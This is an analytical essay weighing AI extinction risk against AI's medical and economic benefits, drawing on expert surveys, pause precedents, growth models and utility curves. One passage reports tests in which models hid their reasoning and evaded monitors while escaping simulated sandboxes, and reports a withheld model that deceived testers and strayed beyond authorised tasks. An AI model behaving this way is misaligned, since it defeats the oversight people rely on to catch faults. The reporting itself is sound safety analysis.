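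The newest panel figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports answers given in May and June 2026. This panel estimated the chance of a smaller disaster, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The experts gave separate estimates for a world where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and one where it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

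| Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through loss of control | 10% |
| 29 AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over a tenth of humanity, by 2100 | 2% |
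| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills over a tenth of humanity, by 2100 | 10% |

Merging the panel's two forecasts into one would be useful, but it requires a probability of rapid progress. An earlier report from the panel seemed to supply it. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the experts had in fact predicted what share of panellists in 2030 would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress, so their forecast of that vote can't be used as the missing probability.

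The spread in the table matters a great deal for policy. Suppose a delay would remove the whole risk of extinction, and that superintelligence would end all deaths on arrival if it did not cause extinction. Counting only people now alive, and assuming 62 million deaths a year, deaths during the delay would equal the expected deaths it prevented after about six months using the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk, about four years using the AI experts' estimate, and about thirteen years if the risk were 10 percent.

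Some surveys produce much higher numbers, often because they ask about a lesser event. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10 percent chance of turning catastrophic by 2030, but a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. The choice of respondents also matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the researchers' question to an audience at Harvard, whose median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 percent. People who attend an event about extinction are probably more worried than most.

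Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the same general question that researchers were asked. The middle 90 percent of the models' answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the human researchers. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating published polls and other human writing, so citing their 10 percent as further evidence would count the same opinions twice.

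Discussion doesn't seem to bring people's estimates closer together. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 forecasters debated the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The worried group's median estimate was 20 percent and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent, and neither group moved much. They nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The worried group put the chance that AI would severely harm humanity, such as through extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, at 40 percent, and the sceptics put it at 30 percent. So they disagree partly about how soon the danger will come, and therefore about *c*, the chance that AI becomes capable enough for either extreme outcome, within this century.

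### Estimates of the benefits

Researchers in the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes. The median estimate was 10 percent for "extremely good" and 5 percent for "extremely bad", and the means were 23 and 9 percent. Most respondents gave some probability to both. By these figures, neither outcome is remote, and the good one is about twice as likely.

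But the two outcomes differ in size. The survey's example of an extremely bad outcome was human extinction. Its example of an extremely good one was rapid growth in human flourishing, which could fall far short of a cure for ageing. The researchers were also divided about the pace of AI progress. Grace and colleagues found that 38 percent would feel most optimistic about humanity's future if AI advanced faster over the next five years, 35 percent if it advanced more slowly, and 27 percent if it continued at its current speed.

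The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports more specific forecasts from the same panel, which answered questions about benefits in June and July 2026. The median expert expects life expectancy in the United States, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. The experts also expect rapid progress to cut deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 from 1.65 million to 500,000, and to raise economic growth in rich countries that year to 5 percent, from about 2 percent in recent decades. They doubt that people would feel much more satisfied with their lives.

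We can roughly compare these gains with the panel's forecast of catastrophe. Moving from slow to rapid progress adds 8 percentage points to the chance of disaster by 2100. Each person's chance of dying in the disaster would rise by 0.8 percentage points if it killed a tenth of humanity, and by 8 if it killed everyone. For someone with forty years left, that is an average loss of between four months and just over three years. The gain is ten years of life expectancy, though only in the United States and only by 2100, when a baby born today would be in its seventies. This calculation combines medians from separate questions, so it may not match any one person's opinion, and it leaves out the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. Still, accelerationists can make a respectable case from these forecasts without assuming that anyone will live for centuries.

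Neither survey reports a probability that AI will cure ageing or end poverty. A median life expectancy of 95 suggests that the typical expert thinks a cure for ageing by 2100 is less likely than not, even after rapid progress, but that expert could put the chance at 40 percent or at one in a thousand. Grace and colleagues followed up their extremely bad outcome with three questions about extinction and report no similar follow-up for the good one. Accelerationists can fairly complain about this gap, but it also makes their own confidence in the cures harder to support.

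### Ten percent is not a Pascal's wager

When critics compare the fear of AI to Pascal's wager, advocates of caution usually reply that 10 percent is an ordinary probability. The essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* makes this argument. Its writer asked people working in AI safety how likely humanity was to go extinct within a decade, and they said 10, 20 or 50 percent, and sometimes 99. Nobody said one in a sextillion and then multiplied it by septillions of future people. The writer's own guess is about 1 percent, roughly the chance that a person has coeliac disease. People plan for such chances all the time, and an engineer developing malaria vaccines would put the chance of their work killing everyone far lower.

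This is a good answer to anyone who thinks extinction is too improbable to consider. But the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2026 that both the critics and the people who answer them use the wrong probability. He imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land on heaven in return for a wallet. Hell has a 50 percent chance, but paying would be absurd, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin. A case is a Pascal's mugging when the payment has only a minute chance of changing the outcome, however likely the outcome is.

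Officials face a similar problem with forecasts. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20 percent forecast about whether any particular action would change it. The expert panel comes closer to what Thornley asks for, since it compares slow and rapid progress. But the difference between those two scenarios doesn't measure the effect of a law meant to move from one to the other.

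### A campaign for a treaty and a month of speed

Suppose one person's campaign for an AI treaty has a one-in-a-thousand chance of securing a treaty that would otherwise fail, and that the treaty would lower the risk of extinction by 2 percentage points. The campaign then has a one-in-50,000 chance of saving humanity, so in expectation it would save 160,000 of the people now alive. Those odds are long, but voters in large elections often face longer odds of deciding the result, and few people call voting a Pascal's mugging. Thornley thinks individuals can pass his test because only a few acquaintances separate them from presidents and the heads of AI companies. Those connections are some reason to hope for influence, but they don't show how often powerful people listen.

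The campaign also has drawbacks. If the treaty delayed AI by two years, and AI had a 20 percent chance of bringing cures that prevented half of all deaths, the campaign would result in an expected 12,400 more deaths. It might also backfire, for instance by holding back careful developers while reckless ones went ahead. Thornley agrees that people should count the chance that they cause a catastrophe along with the chance that they prevent one. If the two chances were equal, the campaign would not reduce the risk of catastrophe on average, and the expected deaths from the delay would remain.

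About 5.1 million people die each month, so with the same assumptions about cures, bringing AI forward by a month saves an expected 510,000 lives. An engineer who brings the cures forward by a minute saves an expected 12 or so. The engineer has a 20 percent chance of making a difference, because if the cures come at all, they come a minute earlier. By Thornley's test, the engineer's work is much less like a mugging than the campaign is.

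However, developing AI a month sooner saves lives only if cures also reach patients sooner. They won't if a rival company would have reached the same capability at the same time, or if clinical trials set the schedule. And if hurrying raised the risk of extinction by more than about 0.006 percentage points, or one in 16,000, it would cause more expected deaths among people now alive than it prevented. Nobody can measure a change that small, so even someone who knew the overall risk exactly couldn't say whether speeding up by a month was good or bad.

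### Whether anyone should trust the numbers

Some sceptics who mention Pascal object instead to basing laws on personal guesses that no track record supports, whether the guess is 10 percent or 0.1 percent. Sarma and colleagues confirm that the field has no resolved forecasts for judging anyone's accuracy about advanced AI. People with similar training looking at the same data in the same organisation often disagree widely about the risk. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how researchers asked the question. The graduates gave much lower estimates when they first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

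Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' complaint that speculation about the future distracts society from harms AI already does, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who led the researcher survey, responds to the suspicion that worried people were more likely to take part. The invitation didn't mention risk, and only about a tenth of respondents were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought little or very little about the subject gave the same median of 5 percent. This is good evidence that worried volunteers didn't produce the result, but it also means that many of the survey's answers were first impressions.

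Grace says that a decision to rush or regulate a technology already depends on guesses about its benefits and harms. She doesn't claim that the estimates are reliable, only that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unspoken guesses of whoever is in charge. A government that ignores the 5 percent estimate still has to choose a pace, and if it acts as though the risk were zero, it is relying on a number with even less support.

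The sceptics' objection applies at least as strongly to a cure for ageing, since nobody has cured ageing before and hardly anyone has published a survey about it. There is better evidence for more modest benefits. American life expectancy rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023, and another 13 over the next 77 years would bring it to 92. The panel's forecast of 95 after rapid AI progress is only slightly above that trend. Modest harms are also documented, for example in the FBI's figures on cybercrime losses. A consistent sceptic would therefore set aside both extremes and compare better medicine with more fraud, a comparison that supports neither a worldwide ban nor a rush.

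Short-range forecasts of AI progress have been fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. Three-quarters of those forecasters put the chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes above 10 percent, so worry evidently didn't spoil their judgement about the coming year. But predicting a test score a year ahead is very different from predicting extinction.

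Another reason for doubt is the optimiser's curse. People tend to choose the action with the highest estimated value, and that estimate is often the highest partly because of an error in the action's favour. The more speculative the estimate, the larger that error is likely to be. A donor choosing among safety projects and an investor choosing among companies that promise to end ageing should therefore both expect their choice to turn out worse than estimated.

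Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Under the same approach, governments would prepare for dangerous AI, and they would also prepare for a flood of promising medicines, perhaps by expanding their capacity for clinical trials.

### What AI can now do

Events in 2026 have shown that many experts underestimated *c*. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI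 announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Klainerman reports in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that the company released hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts on 6 October, including work on the Riemann hypothesis and two more of the seven problems.

Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, experts raised their forecasts of how much AI will affect society by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 percent success. An Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

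A higher *c* makes both extremes more likely. Suppose that *g*, the chance that such an AI has aims that are good for people, is 90 percent. If *c* rises from 50 to 80 percent, the chance of the cures rises from 45 to 72 percent and the chance of catastrophe rises from 5 to 8 percent. The proofs therefore support Barnett's point that people can't fear a very capable AI and also assume it would be useless in medicine, but they provide no evidence about *g*.

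Klainerman accepts that many of the new results are correct, but he doubts that they are much evidence about *c* either. He argues that solving hard problems doesn't show that AI can invent new concepts or keep improving itself without human help. He contrasts Niels Abel, who proved that no general formula using roots solves equations of the fifth degree, with Évariste Galois, whose theory explained why and transformed algebra. So far, AI may resemble Abel more than Galois. Yet a system might not need Galois's originality to design a pathogen or find a drug, and AI is already helping to build its successors.

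Mathematics is also unusually favourable to AI, because a computer can check a proof without a laboratory experiment. Ideas for drugs have to be tested in a laboratory, so if AI produces them faster than laboratories can test them, many of the extra ideas will only add to a backlog.

A treatment that works in the laboratory still has to go through human trials, which take years. A treatment for ageing might need especially long trials to show that patients live longer. Regulators then have to approve the treatment, manufacturers have to make enough of it, and health systems have to deliver it. Many of the panel's forecasters blamed poverty and weak health systems for the continuing deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, and doubted that AI-discovered treatments would do much to reduce those deaths soon. Others thought AI might help by reducing poverty. The proofs make discoveries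 more likely but provide little evidence about how quickly sick people around the world will benefit.

### Whether AI does what people intend

The 2026 evidence about *g* is more worrying. In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee. They increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they can better control what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. Researchers also told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions, and recent models evaded the monitor more often than earlier ones had. The models were following instructions, so the experiment tested whether they could escape, not whether they would try to on their own. If they did try, monitoring their actions would be a less reliable safeguard than it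 was with earlier models.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in September that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. This counts against Barnett's claim that models have become steadily better at doing what their users want. But deceiving testers is far from taking over the world, and an accelerationist can reasonably say that the company's safeguards worked, since it found the fault and gave up the launch.

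Whether companies can keep holding back dangerous models depends on whether tests can detect the faults. OpenAI could hold this model back because its faults were visible. The Institute's findings suggest that faults may be harder to see in later models, so a company relying on the same tests could release a dangerous model that had passed them all.

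## Whether a delay stays temporary and an AI takeover loses everything

The usual case for delaying AI is that a pause only postpones its benefits, while a catastrophe destroys them. Barnett has questioned both claims. In 2023, Barnett raised the worry that if tests can't show whether an AI system is safe, a pause that lasts until someone proves it safe may never end. Barnett has also argued that AIs that took over would create a civilisation of their own.

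### How a pause could become permanent

Some past pauses on technologies were temporary, and others lasted. Biologists soon lifted their voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms. But the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground led to a 1963 treaty that nobody expects to lapse. Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 became part of a plan to close every reactor. Regulators can sometimes stop a technology without banning it. Building nuclear plants is legal in the United States, but the country's nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990, partly because regulators could keep tightening the rules.

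Barnett cited these cases when he estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. A handful of precedents can't establish such a figure. The estimate also covers both restrictions that last fifteen years and permanent ones, and Barnett doesn't find it particularly plausible that humanity would never build advanced AI.

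Bostrom explains how people might postpone a launch indefinitely without ever deciding to. A swimmer at the edge of cold water sincerely means to go in, but not this minute, and feels the same a minute later. Officials could treat each new launch date the same way. Even perfectly patient officials might do so if the people with influence were never very old or very ill. Those people would have decades to spare, and by the time those decades had passed, a new group would have its own reasons to wait.

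The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on who imposes it. A government moratorium can outlast any one developer's lead, and Bostrom thinks it is more likely to become permanent if it comes from a popular movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. He worries more about a tightly enforced global prohibition, because AI development could then not continue anywhere. Scher and colleagues' treaty would impose such a prohibition, although they intend it to end.

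### What a 3 percent chance of permanence costs

Suppose a pause lowers the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 8 percent but has a 3 percent chance of never ending. Without the pause, humanity has a 90 percent chance of a good future with superintelligence. With the pause, the chance is 0.97 × 0.92, or about 89 percent. So the pause makes extinction less likely but also slightly lowers the chance of a good future with superintelligence.

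If *p* is the chance of survival without the pause and *q* the chance with it, the pause improves the odds of a good future only if its chance of becoming permanent is below

1 − *p*/*q*.

In the example, the limit is 1 − 0.90/0.92, or about 2.2 percent. For a pause that halved a 50 percent risk, it would be 1 − 0.50/0.75, or 33 percent. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous can therefore accept a pause that might never end, but someone who puts the danger at 10 percent should care a lot about whether it ends.

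This calculation gives no value to a world that never builds superintelligence, which is too low if people there go on living much as they do now. If that world is worth at least a quarter as much as a good future with superintelligence, the pause in the example is the better choice. On Bostrom's assumptions, that world is worth far less than a quarter as much to people now alive, who have about 40 years left without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with it. Someone who expects superintelligence to help people settle other galaxies would put the fraction lower still. But someone who doubts that superintelligence would bring either centuries of life or the settlement of other galaxies could easily put it above a quarter.

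The word "permanent" also means different things to different people. A sixty-year pause is short for someone who counts every future generation and would wait millions of years to raise humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point, but most people now alive would die before it ended, so their loss would be permanent.

### Competition and the enforcement of a long pause

Advocates of caution can reply that no pause could last forever, because the incentive to break it would be too strong. Bostrom agrees that competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival would need only about a year to catch up if the leading developers halted. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026)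 presents an economic model in which, once the market is large enough, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though they can expect to lose by achieving it.

This makes a permanent pause less likely, but it also makes any long pause harder to maintain. If a rival would break the agreement in its second year, the pause can't provide ten years of safety research. Advocates of caution who want those ten years have to explain what would keep the agreement in force for that long and then allow it to end. Accelerationists have a similar problem if they say both that nobody could enforce a pause and that it would last forever.

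Barnett avoids the contradiction by saying that a long pause would either fail or need something close to a worldwide police state. He estimated that training human-level AI might eventually take only about 10²⁴ computing operations, which is also the limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty. That much computing cost only about $1 million in 2023. The price of computing has halved roughly every two or three years since 1945, so even a ban that made computing ten times as expensive would delay such training by only about a decade. Inspectors can watch a few giant data centres, much as they watch nuclear plants, but they would have to watch far more people if small groups could train a dangerous system on ordinary equipment.

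He adds that the damage could outlast the pause, as with eastern Germans, who still vote differently from western Germans decades after the Berlin Wall fell. One commenter answered that governments would end the pause rather than accept totalitarian rule. That is plausible, at least for democracies, but the pause would then end because its enforcement had become intolerable, whether or not AI had become safe.

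### How a temporary pause could do harm

Bostrom gives fourteen ways a pause could backfire, and most don't require it to be permanent. Developers might move their work to less careful countries or into secret programmes. If the rules exempted national security, armed forces might take over the research, with less public oversight and more interest in weapons. Companies might put their effort into paperwork that makes nobody safer. Even a campaign that failed to win a pause could do harm, because people would be less willing to believe the next warning if no catastrophe followed.

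One reader called most of these examples straw men, because campaigners want a pause that works, and one that drives research underground has failed. But nobody can guarantee that a pause will work, so anyone who proposes one must account for the chance that it goes wrong, just as anyone who proposes launching superintelligence must account for the chance that the safety research was inadequate.

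Another danger is an overhang, a stock of unused computing power and improved methods that builds up while developers are barred from training stronger models. They could use all of it when the pause ends, and AI might then advance more suddenly than if it had never stopped. People would also have had less practice living with systems of intermediate strength. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that cheaper hardware would let more groups build superintelligence, including some that can't afford safety researchers. Barnett notes that fear of a sudden jump could prolong the pause, since each year of waiting makes the jump larger and resuming more frightening.

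In Gan's model, developers could use the extra computing power from a pause to make AI safer. A laboratory whose computing power doubles every six months has four times as much after a year's pause. It can then follow its original development schedule a year late, using an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research and customers. In a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, a policy of this kind leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to work. These estimates rest on judgements rather than measurements, and someone would have to stop the laboratory from using the spare computing power to go faster.

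### Dangers that continue during the wait

A pause also prolongs people's exposure to dangers that an aligned superintelligence might remove, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarises, sets this background risk against the transition risk. It looks for the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of surviving both. Another year of waiting helps if it raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than the background risk takes away. If the background risk is *b* a year and safety research lowers the transition risk at a rate *r*, the two effects balance when the transition risk has fallen to

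*b* ÷ (*b* + *r*).

In Binder's model, if the background risk is 0.1 percent a year and the transition risk falls by about 10 percent a year, people should launch when the transition risk reaches about 1 percent. If the transition risk started at 50 percent, they would wait nearly forty years. That is about four times as long as in Bostrom's basic model, because Binder's model counts only humanity's survival and not the people who die in the meantime. If the background risk were 1 percent a year, people should launch when the transition risk reaches about 9 percent, after about seventeen years.

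Binder concludes from this that a government that fears losing a nuclear war might launch AI when the transition risk is 9 percent, even though everyone else should wait for 1 percent. Such a government faces a higher background risk than humanity does, since its country could be destroyed without humanity dying out. A safety discovery that cut the transition risk from 12 percent to 8 could then make the world more dangerous, because a government that had been waiting would go ahead.

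McAleese tries to put realistic numbers on the comparison, guessing that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that each year of safety research lowers this by about one percentage point. Drawing on Ord's book *The Precipice*, McAleese estimates that nuclear war, environmental damage, natural pandemics and natural disasters such as asteroids together add only about 0.003 percentage points of risk a year. On these figures, waiting reduces the danger from AI about 300 times as fast as it adds danger from these other risks.

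Technologies not yet developed are a greater concern. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other future man-made dangers come to about 8 percent this century, close to his 10 percent for AI. McAleese therefore thinks that speeding up AI might lower the total risk if these dangers are larger than the danger from AI, or growing. But a one-year delay adds only one year of exposure to them. If the 8 percent is spread evenly over the century, that is 0.08 percentage points, about a twelfth of the reduction in risk McAleese expects from safety research. If nearly all the danger fell in the next ten years, the two would be roughly equal. Governments could also slow dangerous biotechnology along with AI, though that would take even more cooperation.

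So far the comparison has treated waiting as the only source of risk outside AI. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) distinguish risk that builds up over time from risk that comes with progress. Nuclear weapons, for example, pose a danger every year they exist. If people must pass through a dangerous stage of technology to reach a safe one, they face less of the first kind of risk by moving faster. At 0.1 percent a year, fifty years in the dangerous stage carry a total risk of about 5 percent, and twenty-five years about half that. Staying there permanently would be worst, because a yearly risk that never falls eventually makes catastrophe certain.

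Progress itself creates risk, for instance when a laboratory first runs a stronger system. In one of the paper's models, the risk per year is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Faster progress also means fewer years, so the total risk of getting from one level of technology to another is proportional to the speed raised to ζ − 1. If ζ is 1, speed doesn't affect the total risk. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. If ζ is below 1, faster progress lowers the total risk.

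Nobody knows the value of ζ for AI, but the case for a pause gives some reason to think it is above 1. Safety researchers need time between one system and the next, and they don't get that time in a race.

In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that if any risky technology already exists, the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may well be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business blog, concludes from this that slowing progress usually makes civilisation more likely to fail. But a safest rate above zero could still be lower than the present rate. The result also concerns technology as a whole, whereas an AI pause would slow only one part of it. The 2024 version acknowledges that slowing particular dangerous technologies could work better than changing the speed of all technological growth.

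Its economic argument also depends on regulation. As people get richer, they value each extra purchase less and their lives more, so they are willing to give up more for safety. Faster growth can therefore bring strict safety rules sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their paper does not support anyone who opposes heavy AI regulation, as Andreessen's manifesto seems to. If governments neglect safety however rich their countries become, much of the benefit of speed disappears. The forum post *Safe Stasis Fallacy* reaches a more careful conclusion than 2PM. It says that standing still has dangers too, but that people who accept this can reasonably disagree about whether to speed up, slow down or stop.

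### Whether an AI civilisation could replace ours

Barnett's argument about takeover starts from a contrast with asteroids. An asteroid that ended all complex life on Earth would leave nobody to settle other galaxies. AIs that killed everyone would still exist and could go on to settle them. In steps, the argument is:

1. The case for accepting very long delays depends on the size of the future that extinction would destroy.
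2. If AIs replaced humanity, they could have an enormous future of their own.
3. An impartial person gives a happy life the same weight whether the mind that lives it runs on cells or on chips.
4. So unless AI lives would be worth less than human ones, a takeover would cost the 8 billion people now alive, but not the astronomical future.
5. People should therefore compare the danger to those 8 billion with the lives that faster AI could save or improve.

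Barnett compares an AI takeover to one generation replacing another, and says that people who find it uniquely terrible value the human species for its own sake. The comparison is strained, because new generations don't usually replace older ones by killing them, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He agrees that a takeover would be an absolute disaster for the people it killed.

One reply is that the successors might feel nothing. Bostrom has called such a future "a Disneyland without children", full of marvels with nobody to enjoy them. Barnett thinks this fear is confused, because he sees no reason why a sophisticated mind would need a biological brain to be conscious. He may be right, but people know that humans are conscious and don't know whether AIs would be, so an impartial person should at least discount the expected value of an AI future for that doubt.

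The successors might also be conscious and devote the universe to something worthless. McAleese, following Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, says it is much easier to give an AI a meaningless goal, such as counting the digits of pi, than a goal such as human flourishing. AIs that cared only about pi would have no reason to create happy minds. Barnett replies that nobody has shown that AIs would care less about well-being than people do, and that they might care more. He also points out that human values could drift during a very long delay, so our own descendants might pursue ends we would find worthless. This is a good objection to a delay of a million years, but a weak one to a delay of ten years.

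Barnett's uncertainty about what AIs would value seems too even-handed, because the AIs in question would have just killed eight billion people. That would be some evidence that they cared little about the well-being of others, though not conclusive evidence, since people have treated other species terribly and still care about one another.

Without settling any of this, it is possible to calculate how much the doubt matters. Let *v* be the expected value of a future under AI successors, as a share of the value of a good human future. Using *p* and *q* for survival as before, and *T* for the length of the future, the longest worthwhile delay becomes

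*d* = (*q* − *p*) × (1 − *v*) × *T* ÷ (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *v*).

For a delay that raises the chance of avoiding a takeover from 89 to 90 percent, the results are:

| Value of the AI future, compared with a good human one | Longest delay if the future lasts a billion years | Longest delay if it lasts a thousand years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 million years | 11 years |
| Half | 5.3 million years | 5.3 years |
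| 90 percent | 1 million years | 1 year |
| 99 percent | 100,000 years | 5 weeks |
| The same | None | None |

If the future is very long, doubt about how valuable an AI civilisation would be hardly affects whether a delay of years or decades is worthwhile. Someone who thinks it would be 99 percent as good as ours should still accept a delay of up to 100,000 years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point. The stakes stop being astronomical only if the AI future is worth, on average, almost exactly as much as the human one, or more. If the future is short, even a moderately valuable AI civilisation greatly weakens the case for waiting.

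Barnett could say that AI lives might turn out much better than ours as well as much worse, so the average is no lower. But if the AI future were worth more on average, someone who cared only about total well-being should welcome the takeover despite the deaths, and Barnett doesn't go that far. Waiting also has option value, because people who survive can learn more about consciousness and create such AIs later if that seems right, whereas a takeover would fix the outcome before they knew whether it was good.

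His stronger reply is that a delay may only postpone a change that is coming anyway. If AIs with the same aims would take over ten years later, waiting gains only ten more years of human life. To claim an astronomical benefit, an advocate of caution has to show that the delay would permanently change who controls the future or what they value. A pause that taught developers nothing would not do that, but safety research could if it produced AIs that let people live and keep a say in what happens.

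Even if Barnett is right about the successors, a takeover that killed everyone would still be a loss for the people alive at the time. A case for caution based only on those people's lives doesn't depend on what the successors would feel or want.

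## Whether losses may rationally count for more than equal gains

Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them at once on tails. Bostrom thinks they might refuse even if the winner also got an extra year. Anyone who counted every year equally would accept the toss with the extra year, because its average outcome is slightly better than the life they already have. People who refuse may understand the odds. They value the years they would lose more than the years they would gain, and someone could refuse to gamble on superintelligence for the same reason.

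### The second forty years

Economists describe such preferences with a curve that flattens as it rises. The usual one has constant relative risk aversion:

*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1−*γ*) ÷ (1 − *γ*).

Here *x* is the amount of something good, such as years of life, *u* is its value to the person who has it, and *γ* is the curvature. If *γ* is 0, the curve is a straight line and every year counts the same. The higher *γ* is, the less each further year adds. "Constant relative" means that people treat proportional gambles alike at any scale, so someone with ten years left would take the same risk to double them as someone with a thousand. If *γ* is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the logarithm of *x* instead.

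Bostrom's bound of 97 percent, the highest risk at which launching superintelligence beats never launching it, treats 1,400 years of life as worth 35 times as much as 40. With a curvature below 1, the bound becomes

1 − (40 ÷ 1,400)^(1−*γ*).

The same formula works for smaller prizes:

| Curvature | Highest risk worth taking to live 1,400 years instead of 40 | To live 80 years instead of 40 | To live 60 years instead of 40 |
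|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.26 | 93% | 40% | 26% |
| 0.35 | 90% | 36% | 23% |
| 0.75 | 59% | 16% | 10% |

Bostrom takes 0.26 as a typical curvature from health economics research, with a range from 0.15 to 0.35. The prospect of 1,400 years of life still justifies a risk of 90 percent or more anywhere in that range. But a person with a curvature of 0.26 would also accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double their remaining years, which many people would surely refuse. Even at 0.75, they would accept a 16 percent chance, about the risk in one round of Russian roulette. The true curvature may therefore be higher than the published estimates. Bostrom also tries an exponential curve, which becomes almost flat for very long lives. With the parameter he chooses and no discounting of future years, the highest acceptable risk is about 85 percent.

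The curvature can't be much higher, though. At 1 or above, a life of zero years has an infinitely bad value, so no benefit could justify even a tiny risk of immediate death. People accept such risks for small benefits all the time, as when they cross a road to buy a newspaper.

Diminishing returns can justify refusing a gamble that looks good on average, and they involve no double standard, because the same utility curve applies to both losses and gains. But they justify less caution than its advocates might hope. A forty-year-old killed by an AI loses the same years as a forty-year-old who dies of cancer during a pause, so diminishing returns don't make either death worse than the other. In the first example of a ten-year delay, counting each life lost in a catastrophe one and a half times reversed the result. Diminishing returns can't justify that extra weight, because the example compared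 deaths with deaths.

### Why money saturates sooner than life

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) applies the same kind of curve to consumption, the goods and services people use. He imagines an AI that makes everyone 10 percent richer each year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Economists value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times an average person's yearly consumption, based on what Americans will pay to avoid small risks of death. Running the AI for another year therefore gains 10 percent of a year's consumption but carries a 1 percent chance of losing something worth six times that consumption. The expected loss is 6 percent, which is less than the gain, so the AI is worth running.

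As people get richer, however, each purchase matters less to them, so a year of life is worth more purchases. They should switch the AI off when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption. With a curvature of 1, they reach that point after 40 years, when they are 55 times as rich and have run a 33 percent risk of extinction. With a curvature of 2, they reach it after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk. If the AI were twice as dangerous, they would lose 12 percent in the first year to gain 10 percent, and should never switch it on.

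Jones then considers a single risk, which people take once when they adopt the AI. Without it, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live to 100 on average. With it, consumption grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once, and the AI may also halve the death rate, so that people live to 200. These are the highest risks worth taking:

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
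|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

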